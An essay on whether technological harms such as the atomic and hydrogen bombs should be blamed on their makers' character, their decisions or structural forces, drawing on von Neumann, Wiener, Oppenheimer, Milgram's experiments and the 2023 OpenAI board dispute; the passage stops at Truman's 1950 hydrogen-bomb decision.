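# Whether Dangerous Technology Is the Fault of Its Makers or of the Technology Itself, and Whether Research Can Be Neutral

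## The two explanations and the cases behind them

When a technology threatens great harm, people tend to explain the threat in one of two ways. Some trace it to the makers' ambition or coldness, or to a bad choice they made when a better one was open. Others trace it to the work itself and to the institutions and rivalries it serves, which they think would have produced much the same result with other people in the laboratories. The atomic bomb is the standard case, followed closely by the hydrogen bomb and the early computer. A fairly small circle of scientists worked on all three, and several of them argued about this question in public.

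John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who had helped to build the atomic bomb and by 1955 sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that year in *Can We Survive Technology?* that the crisis then building "does not arise from accidental events or human errors". He attributed it to a mismatch between technology's reach, which now covered the whole earth, and the size and organisation of states. Novelists and film-makers have mostly traced the danger to the men involved. In *The MANIAC*, his novel about von Neumann, Benjamín Labatut writes that much of the high-tech world was "spurred on by one man's monomania" (quoted in *Nightmares of Reason*, Los Angeles Review of Books). Christopher Nolan, director of the film *Oppenheimer* (2023), called the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer "the most important person who ever lived". Whitfield (2024), in *Oppenheimer*, a review of the film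 for historians, thinks it unlikely that the bomb depended on Oppenheimer alone.

### The history in brief

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. Physicists soon called the process fission and saw that it might sustain itself, since each split frees more neutrons. War was close, and refugees from Europe feared that Germany would use fission to build a weapon. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had thought of a nuclear chain reaction years earlier, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962) credits that letter with starting the American programme. Szilard spent much of his later life campaigning against the arms race.

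The programme became the Manhattan Project, which General Leslie Groves ran for the US Army from 1942. Oppenheimer directed its laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed and built the first bombs. People often confuse the two posts. The Los Angeles Times' *Christopher Nolan’s gripping, despairing ‘Oppenheimer’ ponders history and the future* (2023) carries a correction because it originally described Oppenheimer as the leader of the whole project. Von Neumann advised the military on the height at which to drop the bombs, according to The Hedgehog Review (2023). Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb effort, and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later.

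Military funding for science continued after the war, and in the United States the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission became the main funders of physics and computing. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), did not want to do military-funded research. In 1946 he refused a request for one of his papers, which was relevant to guided missiles.

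The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American scientists then quarrelled over the Super, their name for a proposed hydrogen bomb. It would get its energy from the fusion of light nuclei and could be far more powerful than any fission bomb. A committee of scientific advisers under Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme to build it. Edward Teller, another Hungarian-born physicist, had pressed for the Super since the war and continued to do so. President Truman decided in favour in January 1950, and the United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance.

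### Character, decisions and structure

Blaming the makers can mean two different things. A **character explanation** is the claim that a harm came from lasting traits of the technology's makers, such as ambition, coldness or eccentricity. The philosopher John Doris, in *Character and Consistency*, takes a trait to be a disposition to behave in a certain way when the conditions for it arise. So a person who says that the bomb came from Oppenheimer's ambition, or the Super from Teller's obsession, is also making a claim about how those men would have behaved in other situations, and that claim can be wrong.

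A **decision explanation** is the claim that a harm came from particular choices or errors that the same people could have avoided. For it to be true, those people must have had a real alternative at the time, given the information they had. It doesn't imply bad character, since a careful person can misjudge and a sensible committee can act on bad intelligence.

A **structural explanation** is the claim that the situation (the technology, the project, the rivalry or the funder) would have produced the harm with almost any people in place. Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, introduces the general idea with a dog treat. She stuffs the treat into a ball and throws it, and the ball rolls down a hill into a gully. One could explain how the treat got there by tracing its every movement, but it is better to say that it was in the ball. That explanation would still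 hold if the throw were higher or the wind stronger, and it also shows how to intervene, by catching the ball. What the treat was made of makes no difference. Similarly, a structural explanation of a social event refers to the position a person held and leaves out most of what was peculiar to the person.

A second example, which Haslanger takes from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, shows how the two camps often answer different questions. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. She got it rather than Bob because she wrote the best paper, but there was exactly one A because of the teacher's rule, which would have held if Mary had never enrolled. Similarly, Oppenheimer's gifts and ambition may well explain why he directed Los Alamos, but he may hardly figure in the explanation of why the United States had a bomb by 1945. Some of the quarrel goes away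 once people say which question they are answering, but the two sides still disagree about whether there would have been a bomb by 1945 without these particular people.

### What "technology's own logic" can mean

People who favour structural explanations often say that a technology has a logic of its own. The phrase conflates four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

It can refer to what the technology does when it works as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of the European railways in 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise its army fast and all at once or not at all. Some historians think this helped to start and widen the First World War, though others dispute that. If it did, the railways added to the danger even though nobody misused them and nothing broke down.

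It can also refer to how research tempts people to continue. Oppenheimer described this at his 1954 security hearing: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He meant an attraction to the problem itself, which affects even people with no enemy to defeat or funder to please.

Or the speaker may mean the pressure rivals put on each other. The scientists who wanted an American bomb in 1939 wanted it because Germany might be ahead. Without the German threat, or the belief in it, they would not have had that reason, however interesting the physics was.

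What funders want also shapes technology. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories needed firing tables for guns, which take an enormous amount of arithmetic, so the University of Pennsylvania built the first full-scale electronic computer for the Army. Von Neumann later recalled that for years nobody else had machines able to work on that scale. Computing began with artillery because the customer needed it, though the mathematics did not require that starting point.

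These mechanisms usually occur together, which is one reason people give them a single name, but they call for different responses. A treaty might calm a rivalry without making scientists less drawn to an elegant technical problem, and a new source of funding might end researchers' dependence on the army without making the device less dangerous.

### The substitution test

The natural way to choose between blaming people and blaming their situation is to imagine other people in it. Aircraft accident investigators have made this a procedure. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, describes a "substitution test" that he credits to Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine replacing the person whose act contributed to the accident with someone from the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience. They then ask whether the replacement, seeing events as they looked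 at the time, would have been likely to act differently. Johnston concluded that if the answer is probably no, blame only hides what is wrong with the system.

To explain a harm, the test needs a second part. The first part is whether the harm would remain if other people were in the same situation, and the second is whether it would disappear if the same people were in a different one.

Suppose a side road with stop signs meets a fast main road without them, and four crashes causing death or injury happen there every year for ten years. After each crash, the police find a driver at fault. One was drunk, another was looking at a phone, and many misjudged the speed of an oncoming car. All these findings may be true. But the forty crashes involved about forty different drivers at fault, most of whom get through other junctions without trouble. Those ten years already amount to the first half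 of the test, because the crashes continued even though the drivers changed.

In the second half of the test, the drivers stay the same but the junction becomes a roundabout. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Roundabouts* (2023), converting a junction of this kind reduces fatal and injury crashes by 82 percent, and converting one with traffic lights reduces them by 78 percent. The agency's *Roundabouts Save Lives* (2025) attributes the reduction largely to lower speeds, 15 to 25 miles an hour on average, and to fewer points where vehicles' paths conflict. At the 82 percent rate, the forty crashes of one decade would fall to about seven in the next, with the same mix of careful, distracted and drunk drivers. So most of the harm came from the junction. The drunk driver might still be to blame for some of the remaining seven, and the test gives no reason to excuse him.

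The test is harder to run on the bomb. There was only one Manhattan Project, and nobody can observe forty different directors running Los Alamos, so the evidence has to come from indirect comparisons: other countries' programmes, people who held similar posts, and people who left. The result also depends heavily on who counts as a fair substitute. Johnston asks for someone with comparable qualifications and experience. Another physicist both able and willing to run a weapons laboratory would probably have shared much of Oppenheimer's ambition, in which case the substitution would change little. A substitute with the scruples Wiener had in 1946 might lead to a different answer. A project of this kind may select ambitious people, in which case ambition did contribute to the outcome, but the situation explains why the person in charge was ambitious.

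The outcome also has to be stated carefully. It is much easier to defend the claim that some country would have built an atomic bomb sooner or later than the claim that the United States would have had one ready to use on a city in August 1945. People who argue for the first claim often write as if they had shown the second.

### Why the answer matters

Each explanation implies a different remedy. If the harm comes from character, the remedy is to select people carefully, train them in ethics, and keep the reckless away from dangerous work. If it comes from decisions, better procedures should help, such as a second opinion, more time to deliberate, or a rule that somebody must argue the other side. If it comes from structure, neither of these remedies will be enough, and it is necessary to change the incentives or limit the technology.

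Medicine and industry have long experience of choosing the wrong explanation. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasts a "person approach" to accidents, which attributes them to people's character or bad decisions, with a "system approach". Managers who take the person approach turn to poster campaigns, disciplinary measures and threats of litigation. Under the system approach, they improve defences and working conditions, because the same circumstances can provoke similar errors "regardless of the people involved". Reason adds that safety depends on people reporting their mistakes and near misses, which takes trust, and says the lack of such reporting in the Soviet Union contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. Wrongly blaming individuals can therefore leave an organisation knowing less about its dangers than before.

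In the earlier book, Reason concedes that in rare cases one person's recklessness, negligence or malice does cause an accident. An organisation that had convinced itself that this never happens would have a different kind of problem.

People also have motives for preferring one explanation that have nothing to do with the evidence. Blaming individuals is "emotionally more satisfying", in Reason's words, and it suits managers who want to keep blame away from the institution. The structural explanation suits the makers. Von Neumann had worked on the bomb, and he need not answer for a crisis that involved no human error. He may still be right, but his stake in the explanation is a reason to want more than his word. His remedies also did not all follow from his diagnosis. He thought the world would need new political forms and procedures, which is a structural answer, but he ends the essay by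 asking for "patience, flexibility, intelligence", which are qualities of people.

The dispute has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), partly because writers have made the link and partly because the same choice of remedies is open again. Steingart notes in *Benjamin Labatut, The MANIAC* that the last part of the novel about von Neumann is about machine learning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected in 2019 that analysts sorted the risks of AI into misuse by bad actors and accidents in badly built systems, and so looked only at the last step before the harm. Their example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive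 who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. An analyst can stop at the engineers' decision, or can also consider the pressure and ask whether other engineers in those jobs would have left the braking on.

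## Explaining harm by the makers' character

Anyone who blames a technology's harm on its maker's character has to show that the maker had a certain lasting trait, that the trait shaped the work, and that without it the harm would have been absent or smaller. Kumar's newspaper article *Number cruncher* gives a typical example, describing von Neumann as a charming, hard-drinking raconteur who was capable of "chillingly cold calculation" and became the model for Dr Strangelove, the nuclear strategist in Stanley Kubrick's film. The description covers the trait, but not how von Neumann's coldness affected the weapons he worked on or whether a warmer mathematician in his place would have left the world safer.

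Explaining harm by a maker's character requires different kinds of evidence to show that he had the trait, that it shaped his work, and that the harm depended on it. Evidence of the trait has to come from somewhere other than the harm, because if the only sign of a man's coldness is that he worked on a bomb, his coldness can't explain why he did so. It should also come from several parts of his life, since a trait by definition lasts. To show that the trait shaped the work, one needs letters, minutes or witnesses that show why he chose as he did when he had a real choice. To show that the harm depended on the trait, one needs a comparison with someone in a similar position who lacked it. Biographers usually have plenty of anecdotes about temperament but rarely have this comparison.

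### Von Neumann and Wiener

Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian, came closest to supplying one in *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* (1980), a double biography. Both men were child prodigies and outstanding mathematicians who did weapons research in the Second World War and later worked on computers and the brain. After the war they took opposite sides on the arms race.

Von Neumann worked on the mathematics of the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. *Like the Web Is Part of the Spider*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that after the war he offered to build the government a digital computer for the much heavier calculations that the hydrogen bomb required, and asked for the machine's unused time in return. He also contributed to the hydrogen bomb and became a leading adviser to the Air Force before joining the Atomic Energy Commission. The computer scientist John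 McCarthy, in a review of Heims's book, attributed this to alarm at Soviet expansion (McCarthy, 1980).

During the war, Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. To hit an aeroplane, a gunner has to aim at where it will be when the shell arrives, while the pilot tries to evade the shell. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow designed a system that predicted the aeroplane's position statistically. The Army preferred a simpler design from Bell Laboratories, and theirs was never used in combat, as the physicist Freeman Dyson recounted in The New York Review of Books in 2005. In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Galison (1994) traces cybernetics to this device. Wiener came to treat it as a model of the enemy pilot, then of the Allied gunner, and eventually of the human mind.

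In 1946, Wiener refused to give a missile researcher at an aircraft company a paper he had written for the government during the war. He published his answer in the Atlantic Monthly as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown, he wrote, that to provide scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He argued that scientists who worked on weapons ended up giving unlimited power to the people they trusted least, and that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He acknowledged that censoring his own ideas might sound arbitrary, but he would not accept a censorship in which he had no part. He did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

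Heims attributed the contrast between Wiener and von Neumann to upbringing, moral imagination and mathematical style. In Andersen's favourable review, *Their contrasting selves on opposite sides*, the boldest part of the argument is that von Neumann's taste for bureaucratic power and his ideological rigidity were "of a piece with his mathematical drive for axiomatic certitude". In an axiomatic theory, the mathematician lays down a few statements and derives everything else from them. On this view, a man who wants the world to work like that will have little patience with the contingency and change that make up politics. Wiener, by contrast, had built his mathematics around chance. The journalist Doug Hill, in an article for Technology and Society, adds that Wiener's harsh childhood left him feeling like "an out among ins", and thinks this let him criticise conventional wisdom without risking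 a place among insiders.

The National Academy of Sciences' *John von Neumann* (2024), a memoir of his mathematical career, independently supports part of Heims's account. It treats von Neumann's lifelong commitment to axioms and formal systems as an expression of his "mathematical personality". But that concerns how he did mathematics, and the link to the hydrogen bomb is Heims's own inference.

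Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, objected to that step. In his review he complained of Heims's tendency to connect von Neumann's abstract ideas with practical matters, and the two argued about it in the letters pages of The New York Review of Books in May 1982. Heims replied that a complete separation between thoughts and the thinker was "artificial and naive". He said he had not meant that mathematical style directly caused political views, and he compared the connections to those between the facets of a face in a Cubist painting. Peierls answered that such connections are interesting but hard to find, and that Heims had jumped to conclusions, some of them "superficial or plain wrong". He added that he strongly opposed von Neumann's views on many questions.

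McCarthy thought Heims often assumed what he had set out to prove. He cited Heims's claim that Truman used the atomic bomb solely to intimidate the Soviet Union, and the description of Eisenhower's "atoms for peace" proposals as a "benign veneer". Heims had argued for neither. If a biographer assumes that American policy was wicked, a man's support for it will look like evidence of a defect in him, even though he might only have disagreed with the biographer.

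Heims's reply to Peierls makes his book more plausible but weakens its explanation. If mathematical style and politics are only aspects of the same personality, we can't say that a different style would have led to different politics, and an explanation by character has to make a claim of that kind. Heims weakened the explanation further in 2005, when Dyson accused him of presenting Wiener and von Neumann as "a simple struggle between black and white". Heims protested in The New York Review of Books that only their attitudes to the arms race could fit that description. He said that most of his other themes showed similarities or minor differences, and he listed their mathematical styles among the minor differences. It is hard to see how a minor difference in style could explain total opposition over nuclear weapons. Their styles also overlapped. Wiener took his doctorate in mathematical logic,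 and von Neumann worked out how to build reliable computers from unreliable components, which would be surprising if he could not tolerate disorder.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that Heims had only two men, who differed in too many ways for him to isolate the difference that mattered. Wiener was glad to do weapons work while it could help to defeat Germany and Japan, and he stopped when the war was over and two cities had been destroyed. His temperament had presumably not changed between 1944 and 1946, but his situation had, and so had his judgement of what the government would do with his work. Von Neumann's situation was also different, since he came from Hungary, where a communist government had briefly held power when he was fifteen, and Wiener came from Missouri. Even that background explains little, because Szilard, who campaigned against the arms race, grew up in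 Budapest too.

### What Wiener's refusal changed

Heims's comparison bears on why one man refused and the other did not, but Wiener made only modest claims about the refusal's effect on the world. The paper belonged to a government organisation, and he told the man who wanted it to ask there. The man could get it with enough effort, so Wiener could "only protest *pro forma*". Fenwick (1947), a socialist journalist, admired Wiener's moral firmness but thought the letter revealed the dilemma of a scientist who tries to oppose the arms race within the limits of his accustomed experience. In *Pure Science*, the second part of the same essay, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable and "of limited utility".

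Wiener turned down Defense Department grants, but cybernetics went on without him, and in the 1950s the American field was centered in two military-funded laboratories, at MIT and the University of Illinois, according to Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Call for Ethical Engagement*. MIT put Jerome Wiesner in charge of its new cybernetics unit. Even Wiener's own circle supplied people, including Bigelow, his partner on the gun predictor. Wiener recommended him in 1946 to von Neumann, who made him chief engineer of the Princeton computer.

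Nothing suggests that the letter slowed missile development. It did make Wiener famous, and he used his fame to warn a large public about automation and secret research. He had also sent the letter to other scientists so they could decide for themselves. In his 1988 introduction to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Heims mentions scientists and engineers who later refused to work on missile defence and nuclear-war planning "in a Wienerian spirit". Wiener's conscientiousness therefore did not prevent the harm, at least in the short run, but the case is a weak test because the government already had the paper. Nobody knows what would have happened if von Neumann had refused to join the bomb project in 1943, which would be a much more informative test.

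Wiener's colleagues also offered an explanation based on character. For several years Heims asked mathematicians and scientists what they thought of Wiener's social concerns. Hill reports that they typically called him a great mathematician but an eccentric, and said they couldn't take him seriously when he talked about the responsibility of scientists. Wiener may have been eccentric, but that had no bearing on whether guided missiles would kill civilians.

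### The genius in a novel

Labatut's novel *The MANIAC* (2023) has brought the character explanation to many more readers than Heims had. Labatut calls it "a work of fiction based on fact". Von Neumann's family and colleagues take turns describing him in the first person, and because they are real people, readers can easily mistake their lines for testimony. The engineer Theodore von Kármán speaks of von Neumann's "almost childlike moral blindness", and his tutor Gábor Szegő of "a sinister, machinelike intelligence". Labatut wrote these lines, so they show how a novelist imagined von Neumann and can't help establish that he had these traits.

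The sentence about "one man's monomania", which reviewers like to quote, comes from Labatut's version of the physicist Richard Feynman, and it goes on to name a second cause, the need for computers to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. Labatut's Klára von Neumann likewise blames a place as well as a man when she says that America "brought out the worst in him". Ed Simon, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls von Neumann a "demonic figure" but limits that description to the character in the novel.

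Steingart, a historian of mathematics, objects that Labatut's von Neumann "exists beyond time and place" and that the other scientists in the book are sidekicks who highlight his brilliance. In her view, good historians of science have never denied that such intellects exist, but they place scientists in their times to show the conditions under which those intellects flourish. She also doubts the book's recurring link between mathematics and madness, because mental illness is no more common among mathematicians than among doctors or plumbers, and people remember the few famous cases. Her first objection matters for the substitution test, because one can't ask how von Neumann would have behaved in other circumstances if the story hardly describes his actual ones.

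Hedgecock, in *Jousting with armageddon*, reads the same novel in almost the opposite way. He wrote neural-network simulations forty years ago, and recalls that he and his co-workers had misgivings about them but were "intoxicated by the pleasure of problem solving". He finds that pleasure at the centre of the book. He thinks Labatut's deeply flawed characters show how ideas interacted with personal experience, group processes and the politics of the day, and that the novel challenges the assumption that von Neumann's science was pure, objective and politically neutral. The text gives some support to both readings. The historical prologue and the long final part on the game of Go extend the story beyond von Neumann, but he fills the middle of it, where everyone talks about him.

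Hedgecock also writes that von Neumann "chose Hiroshima and Nagasaki as targets", which goes beyond the record. Von Neumann sat on a committee of officers and scientists that recommended targets in May 1945. Its list included Hiroshima but not Nagasaki, which was added only in July, after Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had ruled out Kyoto. According to the committee's minutes, von Neumann took part in a terrible decision with others, which supports an explanation by character less than if he had decided alone.

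### The finding against Oppenheimer

On 29 June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer access to secret information, and the majority wrote that there was proof of "fundamental defects" in his character. The Washington Examiner's *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, US says* reports that the commissioners did not question his loyalty or allege that he had revealed or mishandled secrets. They relied heavily on his admission that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend, Haakon Chevalier, who had sounded him out about passing information to the Soviet Union.

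Sources differ on how much Oppenheimer's position on the hydrogen bomb influenced the ruling against him. The board that first heard the case had found his conduct over the bomb "disturbing". The majority of the commissioners wrote that he had been entitled to his opinion and that they had attached no importance to it. The Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the case nevertheless lists his opposition to the bomb among the supposed character flaws behind the ruling. This contradicts the commissioners' stated reasons, but it may well be accurate. Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, concluded in 2022 that the Commission's political leadership had wanted to "discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons policy".

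Granholm vacated the decision on 16 December 2022. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she said that the Commission had used "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". Her order also quotes a Commission lawyer who reviewed the case years later and concluded that "the system failed". Oppenheimer did lie in 1943, which is some evidence that he was evasive. But a lie he told to protect a friend, eleven years before the decision, is a poor guide to whether his advice on the hydrogen bomb was sound. Several scientists changed their position on the Super during those years, though their characters presumably stayed the same.

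### What psychologists have found about character

The experiments of Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, have done most to shake the belief that people carry their traits from one situation to another. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) he described how he recruited forty men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven for what he told them was a study of memory. Each man was told to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch at a time along a row of thirty, from 15 volts to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. Whenever the man at the switches hesitated, an experimenter told him in set phrases to continue.

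Twenty-six of the forty men in Milgram's experiment continued to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Students who had heard Milgram describe the procedure expected about one person in a hundred to go that far. *Obedience to Authority* (1974) reports the results of varying the situation. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the men obeyed to the end. When two other "teachers", both actors, refused to go on, four men out of forty continued to 450 volts. When somebody else pressed the switch and the participant had only a subsidiary task, 37 out of forty stayed to the end. The last arrangement most resembles a large weapons project, in which most people do a small part of the work and somebody else uses the weapon.

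Milgram's experiments come close to running both halves of the substitution test. Each version used different men from the same sort of population, and obedience ranged from 10 percent to over 90 percent depending on how the room was arranged. Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) suggests that the effect persists. Burger stopped the procedure at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70 percent of his participants were ready to go further, compared with 82.5 percent in the comparable version of Milgram's. Historians have since found that Milgram's experimenter sometimes departed from his script and that some participants suspected a trick, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

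In *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris uses results like these to argue that most people's behaviour does not come from robust traits, such as a compassion that appears whenever the occasion calls for it. If it did, psychologists who watched people in many situations would find them behaving consistently, and mostly they do not. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal, and found that honesty in one setting was only weakly correlated with honesty in another, at about 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Doris does allow for narrow traits, so a person might be reliably brave at sea but cowardly at a dinner party.

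Narrow traits fit von Neumann and Wiener fairly well. McCarthy remembered that von Neumann was so willing to help other scientists with their problems that his own work may have suffered. Heims pointed out that von Neumann and Wiener both spoke up against the anti-communist witch hunts. Hill regards Wiener as a hero and also as "a difficult, unpleasant man" in private life. Von Neumann may have been cold about nuclear war and warm about nearly everything else. But if the trait is only coldness about nuclear war, saying that it made him advocate a hard nuclear policy comes close to repeating the fact it was meant to explain.

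Philosophers who defend the idea of virtue reply that Doris attacks a crude picture of it. Rachana Kamtekar's *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004) argues that Aristotle and other ancient philosophers understood character as a whole way of reasoning about what to do, not as a set of separate habits triggered by particular stimuli. Others add that Aristotle never expected many people to be virtuous. On this view, it is unsurprising that most of Milgram's participants lacked courage under pressure and a minority had it. Fourteen of his first forty men refused to continue under the same conditions in which the others obeyed. Many of those who obeyed sweated, trembled and stammered, so they were hardly indifferent to the learner.

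Doris answers that if virtue is that rare, it does little to explain or predict what ordinary people do. This seems right when character is used to explain harm. The reply that virtue is rare preserves it as an ideal, but rare virtue does not imply common vice, and somebody who blames a bomb on its maker's coldness needs that coldness to be a lasting and general trait. The fourteen men who refused to continue in Milgram's experiment are a better reason to consider character, because they acted differently from the others in the same situation. An hour in a laboratory also reveals only so much about a career. Personality psychologists generally find that traits predict the average of many actions much better than any single action. Milgram's subjects had a few minutes to decide while a stranger in a grey coat told them to go on, whereas von Neumann had more than ten years to reconsider and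 kept taking on new military posts.

### The heads of AI companies

People now ask the same thing about the leaders of AI companies that Heims asked about von Neumann. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its oversight of the company, but it gave no example in the announcement. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

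The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. According to the summary, the firm found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, and concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, testified in a lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo criticising Altman's conduct, and that most of the screenshots in it came from another executive, Mira Murati. This evidence concerns whether Altman had the trait that the board described, which the people involved still dispute. Very little of it concerns whether the trait made any AI system more dangerous.

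Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, defended their decision in The Economist in May 2024, but they mainly argued that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they asked governments to regulate. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, published in May 2025, is a biography of Altman. Karen Hao also reconstructs the crisis in *Empire of AI*, published the same month, but she compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires and is chiefly concerned with the data, labour and natural resources they take, all of which a new chief executive would inherit.

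Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they did not want Google to control the technology. In 2021 senior people who had left OpenAI over its direction founded Anthropic, which released its own chatbot in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. Both times, people who distrusted the existing leaders created another competitor. This roughly supports the view that replacing the person at the top does little to slow the race. It doesn't show that all the companies take the same precautions. A board has reason to care about candour however many rivals the company has, because directors can't supervise a chief executive if they can't rely on what he tells them.

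## Explaining harm by poor decisions: the hydrogen bomb

Blaming a harm on a poor decision requires identifying when someone made the decision, a better option available then, and a person or body with the power to take it. Such claims are easier to check than claims about a lifelong trait, because officials usually record their decisions.

The decision about the hydrogen bomb is unusually well documented and has a known date. In the autumn of 1949, American scientists and officials argued for three months, mostly in secret, about whether to build it, before President Truman settled the matter. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reconstructs the argument from minutes, letters, diaries and FBI files. Galison and Bernstein wanted to correct the usual story of two unchanging camps, one led by Oppenheimer and James Conant, the chemist who was president of Harvard, and the other by Teller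 and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence.

### From a lunch to a test

Teller and Enrico Fermi, the Italian-born physicist who built the first nuclear reactor, discussed a hydrogen bomb over lunch early in 1942. An exploding fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released energy. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make the explosion larger, so the weapon's power had no natural upper limit. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled that the fission bomb looked so simple at first that he and his colleagues expected to put most of their effort into the hydrogen bomb.

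Both bombs proved harder to build than physicists had expected. The fission bomb took nearly all of Los Alamos's effort, and by February 1944 physicists there feared that deuterium would lose heat too fast to reach the hundreds of millions of degrees needed for fusion. Adding tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen, would lower the ignition temperature, but tritium was extremely hard to produce. Oppenheimer gave the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, a low priority, though he let Teller spend almost the entire last year of the war on it. Galison and Bernstein found no sign that any scientist at Los Alamos had moral doubts about the project during the war.

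In September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, a panel of four scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, advised against building the hydrogen bomb. Compton wrote that they would prefer defeat in war to a victory won through the human disaster the bomb would cause. A small group at Los Alamos kept studying it, and in 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission approved further steps, but the work was slow. Teller later calculated that three senior physicists had spent a combined eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949.

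News of the first Soviet atomic bomb reached Washington in September 1949. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, called for an effort to build the hydrogen bomb comparable to the one that had produced the atomic bomb. Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez went to Washington and warned Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. The Commission then asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort.

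Eight of the nine advisers met at the end of October under Oppenheimer, and none of them would endorse a high-priority programme. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It therefore objected mainly to what the bomb would do. The committee wrote that the bomb could not be confined to military targets and would take the policy of "exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. Its members were not pacifists, since in the same report they asked for more fissionable material and for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield.

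The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote in an annex that a super bomb "should never be produced", whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that American atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviets used one. In a separate annex, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the President to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

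In December Lee DuBridge, a member of the committee and president of Caltech, wrote that he thought thirty atomic bombs could deal with any realistic target as well as a Super. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area. A single Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take reactor time that could have yielded four more. After adding other costs, he estimated that a Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed. McMahon had already used such a comparison to argue against the moral objection, telling Truman that he could see no ethical difference between one Super and 143 atomic bombs if they would burn the same thousand square miles.

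The commissioners split three to two against development. In November their chairman, Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman a memorandum setting out the options (printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised Truman to decide against the bomb for the time being and to say so publicly. Smyth pointed out that a refusal would be easier to reverse than an order to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed.

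The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. He asked Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson for a recommendation. They met twice, and on 31 January 1950 they took their advice, which Lilienthal had signed reluctantly, to the White House. Truman approved it in a seven-minute meeting. In his statement that day, he said only that he had told the Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. According to The New York Review of Books, the public took this as an order to build the bomb, and a further secret order in March removed any doubt.

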